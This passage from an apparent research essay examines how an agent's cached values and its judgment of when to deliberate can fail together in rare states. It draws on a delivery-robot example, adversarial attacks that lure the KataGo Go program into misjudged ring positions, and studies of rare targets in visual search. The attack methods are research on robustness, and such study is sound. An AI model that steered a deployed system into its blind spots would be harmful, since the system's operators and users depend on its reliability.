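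A shared internal representation has a similar effect. Suppose both of the robot's estimates depend on the output of one network that processes the camera image. In half of all robots, the network confuses a rare junction with a common one, so the cached value is wrong 70 per cent of the time and the metacontroller misses 95 per cent of errors. In the other half, which recognise the junction, the figures are 10 and 25 per cent. The averages are still 40 and 60 per cent, but the joint failure rate in rare states is (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.25)/2 = 34.5 per cent instead of 24, and the overall rate rises from 0.26 to 0.36 per cent.

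A single change in the world can also make both estimates stale. Suppose a new company buys the charging stations and starts closing them without notice, so that the chance of finding one shut rises from 1 to 50 per cent. The sale makes the cached value of the detour wrong, along with the deliberation estimate of −0.13 points, which was right before. A check is now worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.2 = 3.3 points, but the robot still uses the old estimate and does not check. Popov and Littlewood mention a similar case in software, where someone sends all the teams the same incorrect instruction and every version fails on the inputs it affects. They left the detailed modelling to later work.

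Some measured evidence suggests that a learned system's answers and its confidence in them can fail together. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstain. Abstaining resembles deliberating because the system declines to act on its quick answer. The researchers used five datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In chest X-rays, for instance, patients with fluid around the lung usually have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who have none.

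On all five datasets, abstaining more often made the remaining answers more accurate on average, but it helped the least accurate group much less. In a task on whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the questions raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the next-worst. In a task on naming hair colour in photographs of faces, abstaining more often lowered accuracy in the worst group, because the network was wrong more often there when it was more confident. The confidence and the answer came from the same network, so this is a fair analogue of a shared representation. But Jones and colleagues defined their groups by whether the shortcut fails, not by how rare the groups are, so the study supports the link between the errors more directly than it supports the role of rarity.

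Other work suggests the opposite. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), small groups supply small samples, which leave a wider range of plausible answers and so lower the model's confidence. A model that abstains when unsure would then abstain more often on rare cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. If a metacontroller's confidence falls in rare states too, it will deliberate most where its cached values are worst, and the covariance could be close to zero or negative. Much may depend on how the system computes its confidence. A method that accounts for how much data it has will tend to be unsure in rare states, but a network that derives its confidence from its own output may still be confident there.

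### The case for neglecting rare states

Even if the correlation is as strong as in the worked example, it may not matter much. If each joint failure loses the robot 7 points, as the shut station did, the average loss is 0.0026 × 7 = 0.018 points per visit, while an ordinary delivery earns about 8. A remedy can therefore gain at most 0.018 points per visit, and most remedies have drawbacks. Checking the list of open stations on every visit would lose 0.2 points each time, eleven times as much as the failures do. Retraining the robot on rare junctions could make it slightly worse at common ones, and one extra wrong turn in every 380 common visits would cancel the whole gain.

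Two economists have put the objection in general form. In Máckowiak and Wiederholt (2014), *Inattention to Rare Events*, people prepare a plan for normal times and another for a rare event, but can absorb only a limited amount of information, κ bits in total. Each bit spent on one situation cuts the variance of their remaining uncertainty about the best action there to a quarter. If p is the probability of a situation, δ the cost of a mistake in it and Σ the initial variance, the best number of bits to spend on the rare event is

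κᵣ = κ/2 + ¼ log₂(pᵣδᵣΣᵣ / pₙδₙΣₙ)

where r stands for the rare event and n for normal times. If the rare event is 1,000 times less likely and the two situations are otherwise alike, someone with seven bits should spend about six on normal times and one on the rare event. This leaves about a quarter of the initial variance in the rare event but only about a four-thousandth of it in normal times. Someone with fewer than about five bits should not prepare for the rare event at all.

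When people do prepare for both situations, the best plan makes probability times expected loss the same for each. A situation 1,000 times rarer therefore has an expected loss 1,000 times as large when it occurs. So an agent can perform terribly in rare states even when it makes the best use of its limited resources.

In the worked example, though, the robot neglects its rare states more than this rule allows. Joint failures in rare states cause twelve times as much loss as those in common states. If the robot's resources worked like the economists' bits, it would do better to move some of them to its rare states until the two losses were equal. This comparison is only rough, because the returns on more training may follow a different pattern.

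There is another reason to doubt that the neglect is optimal. Máckowiak and Wiederholt assume in their main model that people have no time to think once the event arrives. An agent that can think on the spot has less need to prepare, so it can reasonably leave its cached values for rare states poor. It can also reasonably leave its metacontroller poor if the cached values are usually right. Each kind of neglect is sensible as long as the other estimate is sound, so a designer who considers the two separately may end up with both.

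Suppose the designer could reduce the share of errors that the metacontroller misses in rare states from 60 to 30 per cent. This would save 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 7 = 0.0084 points a visit. If the designer used the overall error rate of 1.39 per cent instead of the 40 per cent that applies in rare states, the estimated saving would be 0.0003, about a 29th of the true figure, and the designer might turn down a worthwhile improvement.

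The objection also doesn't rule out checking only on rare visits. That would lose at most 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points per visit and save about 0.017. The robot needs only to recognise that a state is rare, but it may fail to do so if its deliberation estimate is poor.

### When a small average is misleading

The average loss is the sum over all states of μ(s) e(s) m(s) L(s), where L(s) is the loss from a joint failure in s. The objection depends on μ(s) being small in the rare states, so it is weaker if L(s) is very large there or if μ(s) does not stay small.

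| Case | Visits to rare states | Joint failures | Average loss per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 1% | 0.26% | 0.018 points |
| Joint failures in rare states lose 1,000 points | 1% | 0.26% | 2.4 points |
| Rare states become ten times as common | 10% | 2.4% | 0.17 points |
| An opponent always picks a rare state | 100% | 24% | 1.7 points |

**Very high or irreversible stakes.** If one in ten cases where both estimates fail together on a remote lane left the robot stuck in the snow, and its owner had to write off a machine worth 10,000 points, the average loss per joint failure would be 1,000 points. The average loss per visit would then be 2.4 points, more than a quarter of what a delivery earns. The chance of losing the robot would be only 0.024 per cent on each visit, but its chance of surviving 10,000 visits would be 9 per cent. The robot also couldn't learn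 from such a loss, because it would make no further visits.

High stakes alone do not show that the agent has misallocated its effort. In the economists' model, people prepare more for an event when mistakes in it are more harmful, but they adjust only partly. If mistakes become 16 times as harmful, people should move one more bit to the rare event. That cuts their remaining uncertainty there to a quarter, so the expected loss still rises fourfold. An agent that learns from experience can also respond to high stakes. If training minimises squared error, a single loss of 10,000 points produces an error large enough to outweigh thousands of ordinary trips. But the agent must have experienced the loss, and a disaster that follows only one in 40 visits to the rare state may never have occurred during training.

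Sometimes the person who prepares does not bear the whole loss. Máckowiak and Wiederholt show that limited liability, which caps what people can lose, makes them prepare even less for rare events. They apply this to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, where staff needed to vent a reactor after the tsunami had cut off the power, but the emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity. The company's liability was limited, and the damage fell largely on others. They also find that, under reasonable assumptions, someone who cared about everyone's welfare would want people to prepare more than they choose to. The amount of preparation that is best for the robot's owner may therefore be too little for the town.

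Rare failures matter more at large scale only when a handful of failures is unacceptable however many requests go well. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures as the number of requests times the failure rate. A language model that fails once in 100 million requests would fail about ten times in a billion, though a test of 100,000 requests would almost certainly find no failures. But the benefits also grow with the number of requests, so the average loss per request stays the same.

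If a bridge closes after training and the detour runs down rarely used lanes, the robot suddenly visits those lanes more often, but its error rates there stay the same. When rare states make up 10 per cent of visits, the average loss is about nine times as high.

How long this lasts depends on whether the agent keeps learning. The robot took four trips to unlearn the detour to the shut station, and lost 28 points doing so. If 200 rare junctions became common at once and both estimates had failed at 24 per cent of them, or 48 junctions, the robot would lose about 1,300 points (48 × 28) and then recover. A robot whose stored values were fixed after training would keep losing points at the higher rate for as long as the bridge stayed closed.

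Testing before the change may give little warning. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test query's probability of producing an unwanted response and used the largest of these probabilities to predict failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries. This method depends on later queries resembling the test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common inputs can predict the rare failures. In the worked example, an engineer who tested only at common junctions would find joint failures on 0.02 per cent of visits and could not infer from that figure that the rate elsewhere was 24 per cent.

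**An opponent, or the agent itself, can steer into such states.** Multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests assumes that failures are independent and conditions fixed, as *Evaluating LLM Safety* acknowledges. An opponent breaks both assumptions. If a rival courier could close roads so that the robot always ended up at a rare junction, the robot would lose 1.7 points a visit, about 92 times the average in training. That assumes the rival picks among rare junctions at random. If it found the ones where both estimates fail, the robot would lose the full 7 points every time. The rival needn't know the visit frequencies or stored values, because it can try things and repeat what works, as programs that search for weak positions in Go do. If the robot keeps learning, the rival would gain from each junction about four times before having to find another, but if the robot doesn't, the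 rival could keep using the same one.

The agent's own choices can also lead it to states that it overvalues. Suppose a robot chooses among ten seldom-used lanes that are all equally good, and its stored values for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The robot takes the lane with the highest stored value, which will be too high by about 3.1 points on average. The robot corrects errors of this kind by acting on them, but an opponent has no reason to stop steering it toward other errors after it corrects one.

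The objection therefore holds for an agent with limited losses that keeps learning in a fairly stable world. It is weakest for an agent that has stopped learning and faces an opponent, because then the frequency of rare states in training does not predict how often they will come up.

### Whether a stale means counts as a goal

Besides losing points, the agent may appear to have acquired a new goal. If the robot with the bigger battery still turns off to charge, it could now value charging for its own sake (terminalization), or it could just be making a mistake.

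On one view, the detour to the charging station is a local mistake. The stored value reflects what charging was worth as a means of delivering parcels, and the robot would drop the detour as soon as it worked out the consequences. If someone blocked the road to the station, a robot with one stale value would take its next-best action and drive on, whereas a robot that wanted charging for its own sake would look for another route or another station.

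On the opposite view, something is an end if the agent keeps pursuing it whether or not it leads to anything else. If the robot never deliberates at this junction, it fits that description for as long as we observe it. The argument about narrowness also weakens when many states share a value. If the robot bases the value of every detour on one feature, "station ahead", it will turn off at station after station and behave much like a robot that likes charging.

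Forcing the robot to deliberate, then seeing whether it still takes the detour to charge, separates the two views. With the bigger battery it is certain to deliver either way, so driving on is worth 10 points and the detour is worth 10 − 2 = 8. A robot that charges only as a means will drive on. If the robot's designers had built in a reward of 3 points for charging, the detour would be worth 11, and the robot would still take it after deliberating. The devaluation test, which measures what an animal does unprompted after its food has lost its appeal, cannot separate these two robots, because both would take the detour.

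A single trial can still give the wrong answer. If the built-in reward were 1 point, the detour would be worth 9 and the robot would drive on, even though it values charging a little for its own sake. To detect this, an experimenter would have to vary the length of the detour and measure how many points the robot will give up to charge after deliberating, which would be zero if it valued charging only as a means.

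The robot can make the opposite error if it deliberates badly. Many planners look only a few steps ahead and use a stored value for the state where they stop. If the robot's search ends on arrival at the station, it will use the stale value there and turn off toward it, even though charging is only a means to making the delivery. To avoid this, the search has to reach the delivery, and the model has to include the new battery.

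Even a complete search can go wrong if the agent divides up its options in an outdated way. Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes that she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. However carefully she deliberates, she will choose between those two. Similarly, a robot that plans every trip as a series of legs between charging stations will work out which station to stop at, but not whether to stop. It would keep seeking out chargers even if it were forced to deliberate, although it has no built-in reward for charging.

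Aronowitz would say this is more than a mistake. She argues that how people divide up possibilities is part of what they value. Masha is therefore ambivalent, and she could resolve this by changing either how she plans or what she explicitly cares about. On this account, the robot's way of planning would itself be a weak reason to say that it values charging. But Aronowitz's argument concerns humans and other agents whose categories have sources beyond their current rewards. She allows that when a designer picks a simple artificial agent's categories to serve a fixed reward, those categories only reflect the agent's values. The robot falls between these cases because its categories once served its reward but no longer do. An experimenter could test the robot by adding the option of driving straight to the customer and making it deliberate again.

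If the robot then drives on, charging was a means and the mistake view is right about what the robot values, but the other view is still right about what it will do when nobody prompts it. Unless the robot stores the result of its deliberation, the cached value remains 8, and the robot will turn off to charge again on its next trip through the junction.

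## Two tested cases: rare positions in Go and rare targets in visual search

Two lines of research each test part of the argument. Computer scientists have trained opponents that lure a superhuman Go program into rare positions, where two of its learned estimates are wrong at the same time. Psychologists have measured how often people miss targets that seldom appear, and tested whether they miss them because they have learned to stop looking too soon.

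### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it, plays far better than the best humans. Its neural network has two main outputs. The *policy output* gives each possible next move a probability, and the *value output* estimates the chance of winning from a position. The network produces both at once, without looking ahead, so they work like cached values.

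KataGo deliberates by searching. Each search step follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and records the value output's estimate for it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule that steers this search. On its own turns, KataGo follows the move c with the highest score:

V(c) + α π(c) √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

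Here V(c) is the average estimate over the positions already examined after move c, and π(c) is the policy output's probability for c. S is the number of positions examined from this point on, S(c) is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average estimates, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has examined little so far. KataGo then usually plays the move that received the most search steps.

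If the value output rates every move equally, the search divides its steps roughly in proportion to the policy output's probabilities. A move with a probability of 1 per cent then gets about 41 of 4,096 steps, even if it is the only move that saves the game. If the value output also misjudges the positions that follow, those 41 steps reveal no advantage, and the search gives the move no extra steps until some line of moves reaches a position that the value output judges correctly.

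KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its policy output learns to imitate the result of the search, and its value output learns to predict who wins. An error can survive this process because both players share it. If neither copy of KataGo finds a way to capture a certain kind of group, the group stays on the board, and the value output learns from the game's result that such groups are safe. This resembles the censored feedback of a robot that never checks whether the station is open.

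### A weak player that beats a strong one

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained attackers against it. An attacker could run the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies but otherwise played by the ordinary rules.

Their first attacker used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move in each game, its value output put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. So the policy output recommended a losing move, and the value output did not show that the move was a mistake.

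The attacker's own value output, which was trained on games of this kind, predicted that the attacker would win 98.6 per cent of them, and it won 98.8 per cent. A network can therefore evaluate these positions accurately if it trains on enough of them. KataGo also stopped losing to this attacker once it searched just 32 steps per move.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a second attacker with 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling the last empty point next to it. The second attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up in a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. A Go expert on the team analysed one game and found that KataGo could still have saved its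 ring until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

The ring attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo outplays every human at about 128 steps. In 50 games at each setting, the attacker won 82 per cent at a million steps per move and 72 per cent at ten million, a search that can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. With 50 games, the last figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. Even so, more than 2,000 times as much search cut the attacker's win rate by only about a quarter.

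The attacker ranked about as high as a beginner on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it. It wins by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. The team's expert learned this method from the attacker's games and used it to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on that server, which also ran KataGo. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

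### Over 99 per cent until the last move

For most of a typical game that KataGo lost, its value output put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring. Each copy of KataGo wins about half its games in self-play, so if the output had reverted to the best constant answer on unfamiliar input, it would have drifted towards 50 per cent. It did not, perhaps because the positions looked familiar. The attacker gives up most of the board to build its trap, which leaves KataGo with a lead that wins in ordinary games.

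Wang and colleagues set the number of search steps in advance, so KataGo did not control how long it searched each position. Suppose a metacontroller had made that choice using KataGo's value output. At an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, it would calculate that further search could add at most one percentage point, which almost any penalty on computation would outweigh. Yet at KataGo's last chance to save the ring, finding the right move turns a loss into a win, so the true benefit could be about a hundred times as large.

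Nobody has reported running this version, and a metacontroller could use other signals. In some games, for example, KataGo's estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss, and a program could treat such swings as a reason to search longer. The results therefore show that the two outputs can fail together, but not that an agent would choose to think too little in those positions.

### Why rings are hard to judge

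David Wu, who created KataGo, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he suspects the weakness comes from the network miscounting *liberties*, the empty points next to a group, which largely determine how close it is to capture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count liberties, each stone could pass on a running total of those on one side of it. This counts each liberty once in a chain or a branching group, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so the ring looks safer than it is.

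Wu found that editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the group inside stays surrounded. Small rings are extremely common and cause no trouble, but he estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary games. The simple way of counting would then work in almost every game, so training would gain little from a more complicated method that takes up more of the network. Wu put the chance that this explanation is broadly right at more than 70 per cent.

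The policy and value outputs share most of the network, so a fault in the shared part can affect both. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals on pairs of nearly identical boards, one with a complete ring and one without. In one of the later layers, a few sets of signals differed sharply across the whole board. The same signals differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions. These results are consistent with a fault in the shared part, although Wang and colleagues caution that the root cause may lie elsewhere in the network.

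Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution causes the weakness. They built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 steps per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. Even when it searched 65,536 steps per move, an attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games, again by capturing rings. Convolution therefore does not seem necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, because playing only against an equal with the same habits may discourage exploration. That is compatible with the other part of Wu's explanation, the shortage of rings in the training games.

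Rarity alone is not enough to make KataGo fail. Go has so many possible positions that nearly every one KataGo meets after the opening is new, and it usually plays them superbly. KataGo has trouble when a rare position has to be judged by a different method from the common positions it resembles. The attackers searched for failures, so their success rates do not measure how often KataGo would misjudge a rare position picked at random. KataGo's values for rings are undertrained, but they cannot be stale because the rules of Go stay the same, so the experiments do not test the part of the argument about stale values.

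### When thinking relies on the same stored values

More search improved KataGo's judgement in some positions. The team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, searching 1,600 steps, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 steps, it found a winning move in eight of them. But Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million steps per move. When they let it search a billion steps, it still chose a losing move in all five.

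The difference seems to lie partly in how far ahead the capture is. Search exposes the error only when some line of moves gets close enough to the capture for the value output to reflect it. In 25 games against a KataGo with little search, the shortest route from its last chance to prevent the capture to the capture itself averaged 6.4 moves. In 25 games against a KataGo searching ten million steps, it averaged 8.4. The attacker in the second set of games had practised against deeper search and had probably learned to set up captures that take more moves.

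KataGo's search is thus a weaker remedy than the robot's check. When the robot queries the list of open stations, it gets information missing from its stored values. KataGo's search mostly relies on the same value output that caused the mistake. KataGo's losses are not joint failures in the strict sense, since it searched at great length before them.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had chosen by hand. Within about two months, when a few tenths of a per cent of games started this way, he reported that the policy and value outputs had shifted dramatically for many of these positions. This supports his view that rings had been too rare in training. After about five months, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new KataGo network that used search.

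Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks. It then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 steps and 17.5 per cent at 100,000, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. The repaired network was harder to beat, since the attacker needed more computation for each gain in its win rate.

Tseng and colleagues later attacked networks with more than twice as much of this training. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo partly against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the updated KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had practised against, usually in more than 95 per cent of games, but the last attacker could still beat it.

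| Program | Repair before the attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in self-play | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from the newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
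| KataGo variant | Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | None, but a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

These figures cannot be used to rank the repairs, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Each repair worked on the positions it covered but left gaps nearby. The successful attacks varied the size and location of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that such variations look minor to human players and are about equally easy for them to defend against, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to the next.

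One new attacker exploited a different weakness, beating the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 steps. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a place where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from taking one back. KataGo's developer describes this as a blind spot of both outputs, only two or three moves deep. Because the trap is so shallow, longer searches resisted it better than they resisted the ring attacks. The rule almost never affects the best move, and the same shape is usually harmless, so the developer's best guess is that the network never learned the one arrangement in which the rule matters. Similarly, Dasgupta's small network ignored the proportion of taxis when that proportion never varied in training.

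Another attacker, trained against the program that had gone through nine rounds of repair, won 81 per cent of games when the program searched for 512 steps but only 4 per cent when it searched for 4,096. Here a moderate increase in search removed nearly all of the harm. How much search helps therefore depends on how deep the particular error is, and an agent would need to know that depth at least roughly to decide how long to think.

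### Looking for something that is seldom there

People searching a picture usually decide for themselves when to stop, whereas the experimenters decided when KataGo stopped. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for target objects in cluttered displays. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In another version, where some targets were much more common than others, people missed 11 per cent of those that appeared in 44 per cent of displays, 25 per cent of those that appeared in 10 per cent, and 52 per cent of those that appeared in 1 per cent.

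Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare. Targets can be very rare outside the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) gives a figure of three or four cancers for every 1,000 women who have a screening mammogram in North America. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites miss rates of up to 30 per cent for radiologists. At a 30 per cent miss rate, screening would miss about one cancer per 1,000 women.

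When targets are rare, a searcher with a higher miss rate can still miss fewer targets in total. In 1,000 displays, a searcher who misses 7 per cent of 500 targets misses 35, while one who misses 30 per cent of 10 targets misses only three. Judging the two by total misses would favour the second searcher, just as averaging over all visits hides an agent's failures in rare states.

### Do people learn to stop too soon?

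The usual explanation is that people learn how long it is worth searching. After many displays with no target, they lower their *quitting threshold*, so they inspect fewer items before answering that there is no target. This threshold resembles a deliberation estimate because it is a learned guess about when further searching will help.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, describe an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which 10 per cent of displays contained a target. In that experiment, 76 per cent of the misses happened because people never looked at the target. In the rest, they looked at it but didn't report it, probably because they had come to demand more evidence before calling something a target.

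Searchers may be right to stop sooner when targets are rare. Suppose a searcher has checked 12 of the 24 items in a display without finding a target. If half of all displays have a target, the chance that the next item is one is 2.8 per cent. If 1 per cent of displays have one, the chance is 0.04 per cent, about 66 times lower. If each glance takes effort and a miss matters equally in both cases, the searcher should stop sooner in the second. Miss rates alone therefore do not show that people deliberate too little.

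The results of the mixed version of the 2005 experiment are hard to explain by a quitting threshold alone. Searchers can't tell which kind of target a display might contain until they find one, so they have to use the same stopping point for every kind. If they had missed targets only by stopping early, they should have missed rare and common ones about equally often, provided both were equally easy to spot. Instead, they missed the rarest targets nearly five times as often as the most common.

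Becker and colleagues removed the opportunity to quit. In their first experiment, 193 people searched for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw still displays for six seconds each. Others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with new ones entering as old ones left, and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. These people had no separate displays to give up on, so a quitting threshold for each display could not explain their misses.

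Across moving and still displays, people found 48.4 per cent of targets when targets appeared in 40 per cent of the displays or six-second periods, and 43.5 per cent when they appeared in 10 per cent. Rarity had about the same effect in both kinds of display. In a second experiment, each person searched for a common target and a rare one at the same time. The result was similar, with people finding 41.4 per cent of common targets and 36.8 per cent of rare ones.

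Becker and colleagues therefore favour an *activation threshold* explanation. On this account, the visual system first gives every item a rough score for how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target, and people closely examine only the items whose scores pass a threshold. If rarity raises the threshold, people will skip more of the rare targets, however long they search.

The evidence against quitting is weaker than the title suggests. The effect of rarity was only about five percentage points, and each group's average was uncertain by about two points, so the experiment could not have shown whether the effect was, say, half as large in moving displays. In the still displays, people answered "absent" faster when targets were rare (after 3.9 seconds on average instead of 4.2), as the quitting account predicts. However, pressing the key did not end the display, so quitting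 saved them no time. The results show that the effect can arise without quitting, but not that quitting plays no part when people are free to move on.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a different cause. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a T of a given colour. Targets appeared in 10 per cent of displays for some people and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

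Dewis and colleagues relied on people's reports of mind wandering and did not control when it happened. Their response times also suggest that something besides mind wandering contributes to the low-prevalence effect. People took longer to answer "absent" when their minds had wandered, but those who searched for rare targets answered "absent" faster. If mind wandering is the main cause, the effect is less relevant to the deliberation estimate, because people would be missing targets through inattention rather than a judgment that further looking isn't worthwhile.

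### A rare target in a familiar situation

The analogy with the robot is limited because the target in these experiments is rare but the searcher's situation is common. A display that contains a target looks like the hundreds without one until the searcher finds it. The searcher is therefore in the same common state on every trial, and has plenty of experience of how rarely looking longer helps there. The premise about deliberation estimates concerns states in which the agent has had little such experience.

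The effect is closer to the case of a robot that can't distinguish a rare junction from a common one. It supports that part of the argument and shows that a stopping rule that is reasonable on average can still fail often in the rare case.

People adjust to the stakes to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people searched for targets that differed in both frequency and reward. When the two conflicted, frequency affected performance more. But people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. This suggests that people neglect rare targets partly because of how they set their priorities, not just because of what they are able to see.

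Most other attempts to reduce the misses have failed. *Individual differences* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It inserted short bursts of displays with common targets and feedback on each answer among longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback.

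The bursts resemble Wu's seeding of KataGo's training with ring positions, since both briefly make the rare case common. The bursts also give searchers the feedback they otherwise lack when they answer "absent". But they increased false alarms too, so people may have become more willing to report a target as well as better at finding one. In airport screening or radiology, more false alarms mean more bags to open and more healthy patients to recall.

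## Ways to break the link between the two failures

An agent that could tell when it had little experience of a state could deliberate more there. Its metacontroller would then miss the fewest errors in the states where its cached values were wrong most often, so the two estimates would fail in different places. This is the strongest objection to the argument that they fail together, and two well-known models of how brains choose between habit and planning already work roughly like this.

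### Letting the more certain system decide

In the model by Daw and colleagues, a planner and a caching learner each estimate the value of every action, and the agent uses whichever estimate has the smaller variance. This variance measures the agent's uncertainty about an action's value, not how much the action's payoffs vary. For example, an agent that has tried an action often enough to know that it pays off half the time has almost no variance in its estimate of that action's value.

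In the simulations, the planner and the caching learner start out equally uncertain. The planner's uncertainty falls sooner because anything it learns about one part of the task immediately changes its estimates of all the actions that lead there, while the caching learner has to pass the information back one state at a time. But the planner also makes a small error at each step of its search, and practice does not remove it. For an action two steps from the food, the caching learner therefore ends up more certain and takes control, so the simulated rat shifts from planning to habit as it gains experience.

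In a second task, pressing a lever brought one food and pulling a chain brought another, so the simulated rat had to spread its experience over more states and actions. The caching learner never caught up with the planner, which kept control of both actions even after long training. Less experience of each action led to more planning, which is consistent with the objection.

Being unsure of a value is not always a reason to think, because the answer may not change the choice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, therefore turned uncertainty into an estimate of the value of computation. Their caching learner stores a probability distribution for the value of each action instead of a single number. Suppose that planning would reveal the true value x of the action that now looks best. The agent gains from knowing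 x only if x is lower than q₂, the stored value of the next-best action, because only then does it switch. The expected gain, called the value of perfect information, is

VPI = ∫ (q₂ − x) p(x) dx, taken over all x below q₂

where p(x) is the stored probability density. For any other action, the agent gains if x turns out higher than the best stored value, which gives the integral that Russell used for moves in a game. The agent plans if the VPI is greater than the average reward it earns per unit of time multiplied by the time that planning takes.

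For the robot, that product is again 0.2 points. Suppose it has stored values of 8 for the detour and 5 for driving on, with a bell-shaped distribution around the 8. If the standard deviation is 2 points, perfect information about the detour is worth 0.06 points, so the robot should act at once. If it is 3 points, the information is worth 0.25 points, so the robot should check. The break-even point is a standard deviation of about 2.8 points.

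The same threshold applies to driving on, since the gap between the two stored values is the same. The standard deviation of the stored average for driving on is 5/√n after n trips, so it stays above 2.8 for the first three trips and falls below on the fourth. The robot would stop deliberating within a week at a junction it passes daily, but would go on for about three years at one it reaches once a year. On any given day, the junctions where it still deliberates will mostly be ones it rarely visits.

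People's reaction times fit this account. Keramati and colleagues compare their model with an experiment in which people learned by trial and error whether to respond to each of two symbols. People took longer to start responding while they were learning the rule than afterwards, and they slowed down again when the experimenters reversed the rule without warning. The movement itself took the same time throughout, so they probably spent the extra time deciding.

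If an agent correctly tracked its uncertainty separately for each state, it would keep deliberating longest in rarely visited states. This would break the link between the two failures, at least when the cached values are wrong because of too little training.

### What a visit count leaves out

A low visit count suggests that a value may be undertrained, but the count is a poor guide to whether the value is stale. By its fifth yearly visit, the robot has enough results to stop deliberating. Yet if stations shut once in 10,000 steps and 100,000 steps pass between visits, the staleness formula gives a 91 per cent chance that something has changed since the previous visit. The detour is an even harder case because it brought exactly 8 points every time the station was open. After two or three trips, an agent that judges its uncertainty from the spread of past results would be almost certain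 of getting 8 points again.

Suppose half of the wrong values in the rare states of the worked example are undertrained and half are stale. A metacontroller that caught every undertrained value but still missed 60 per cent of the stale ones would cut joint failures in those states from 24 to 12 per cent of visits. That rate would still be about 600 times the 0.02 per cent in common states.

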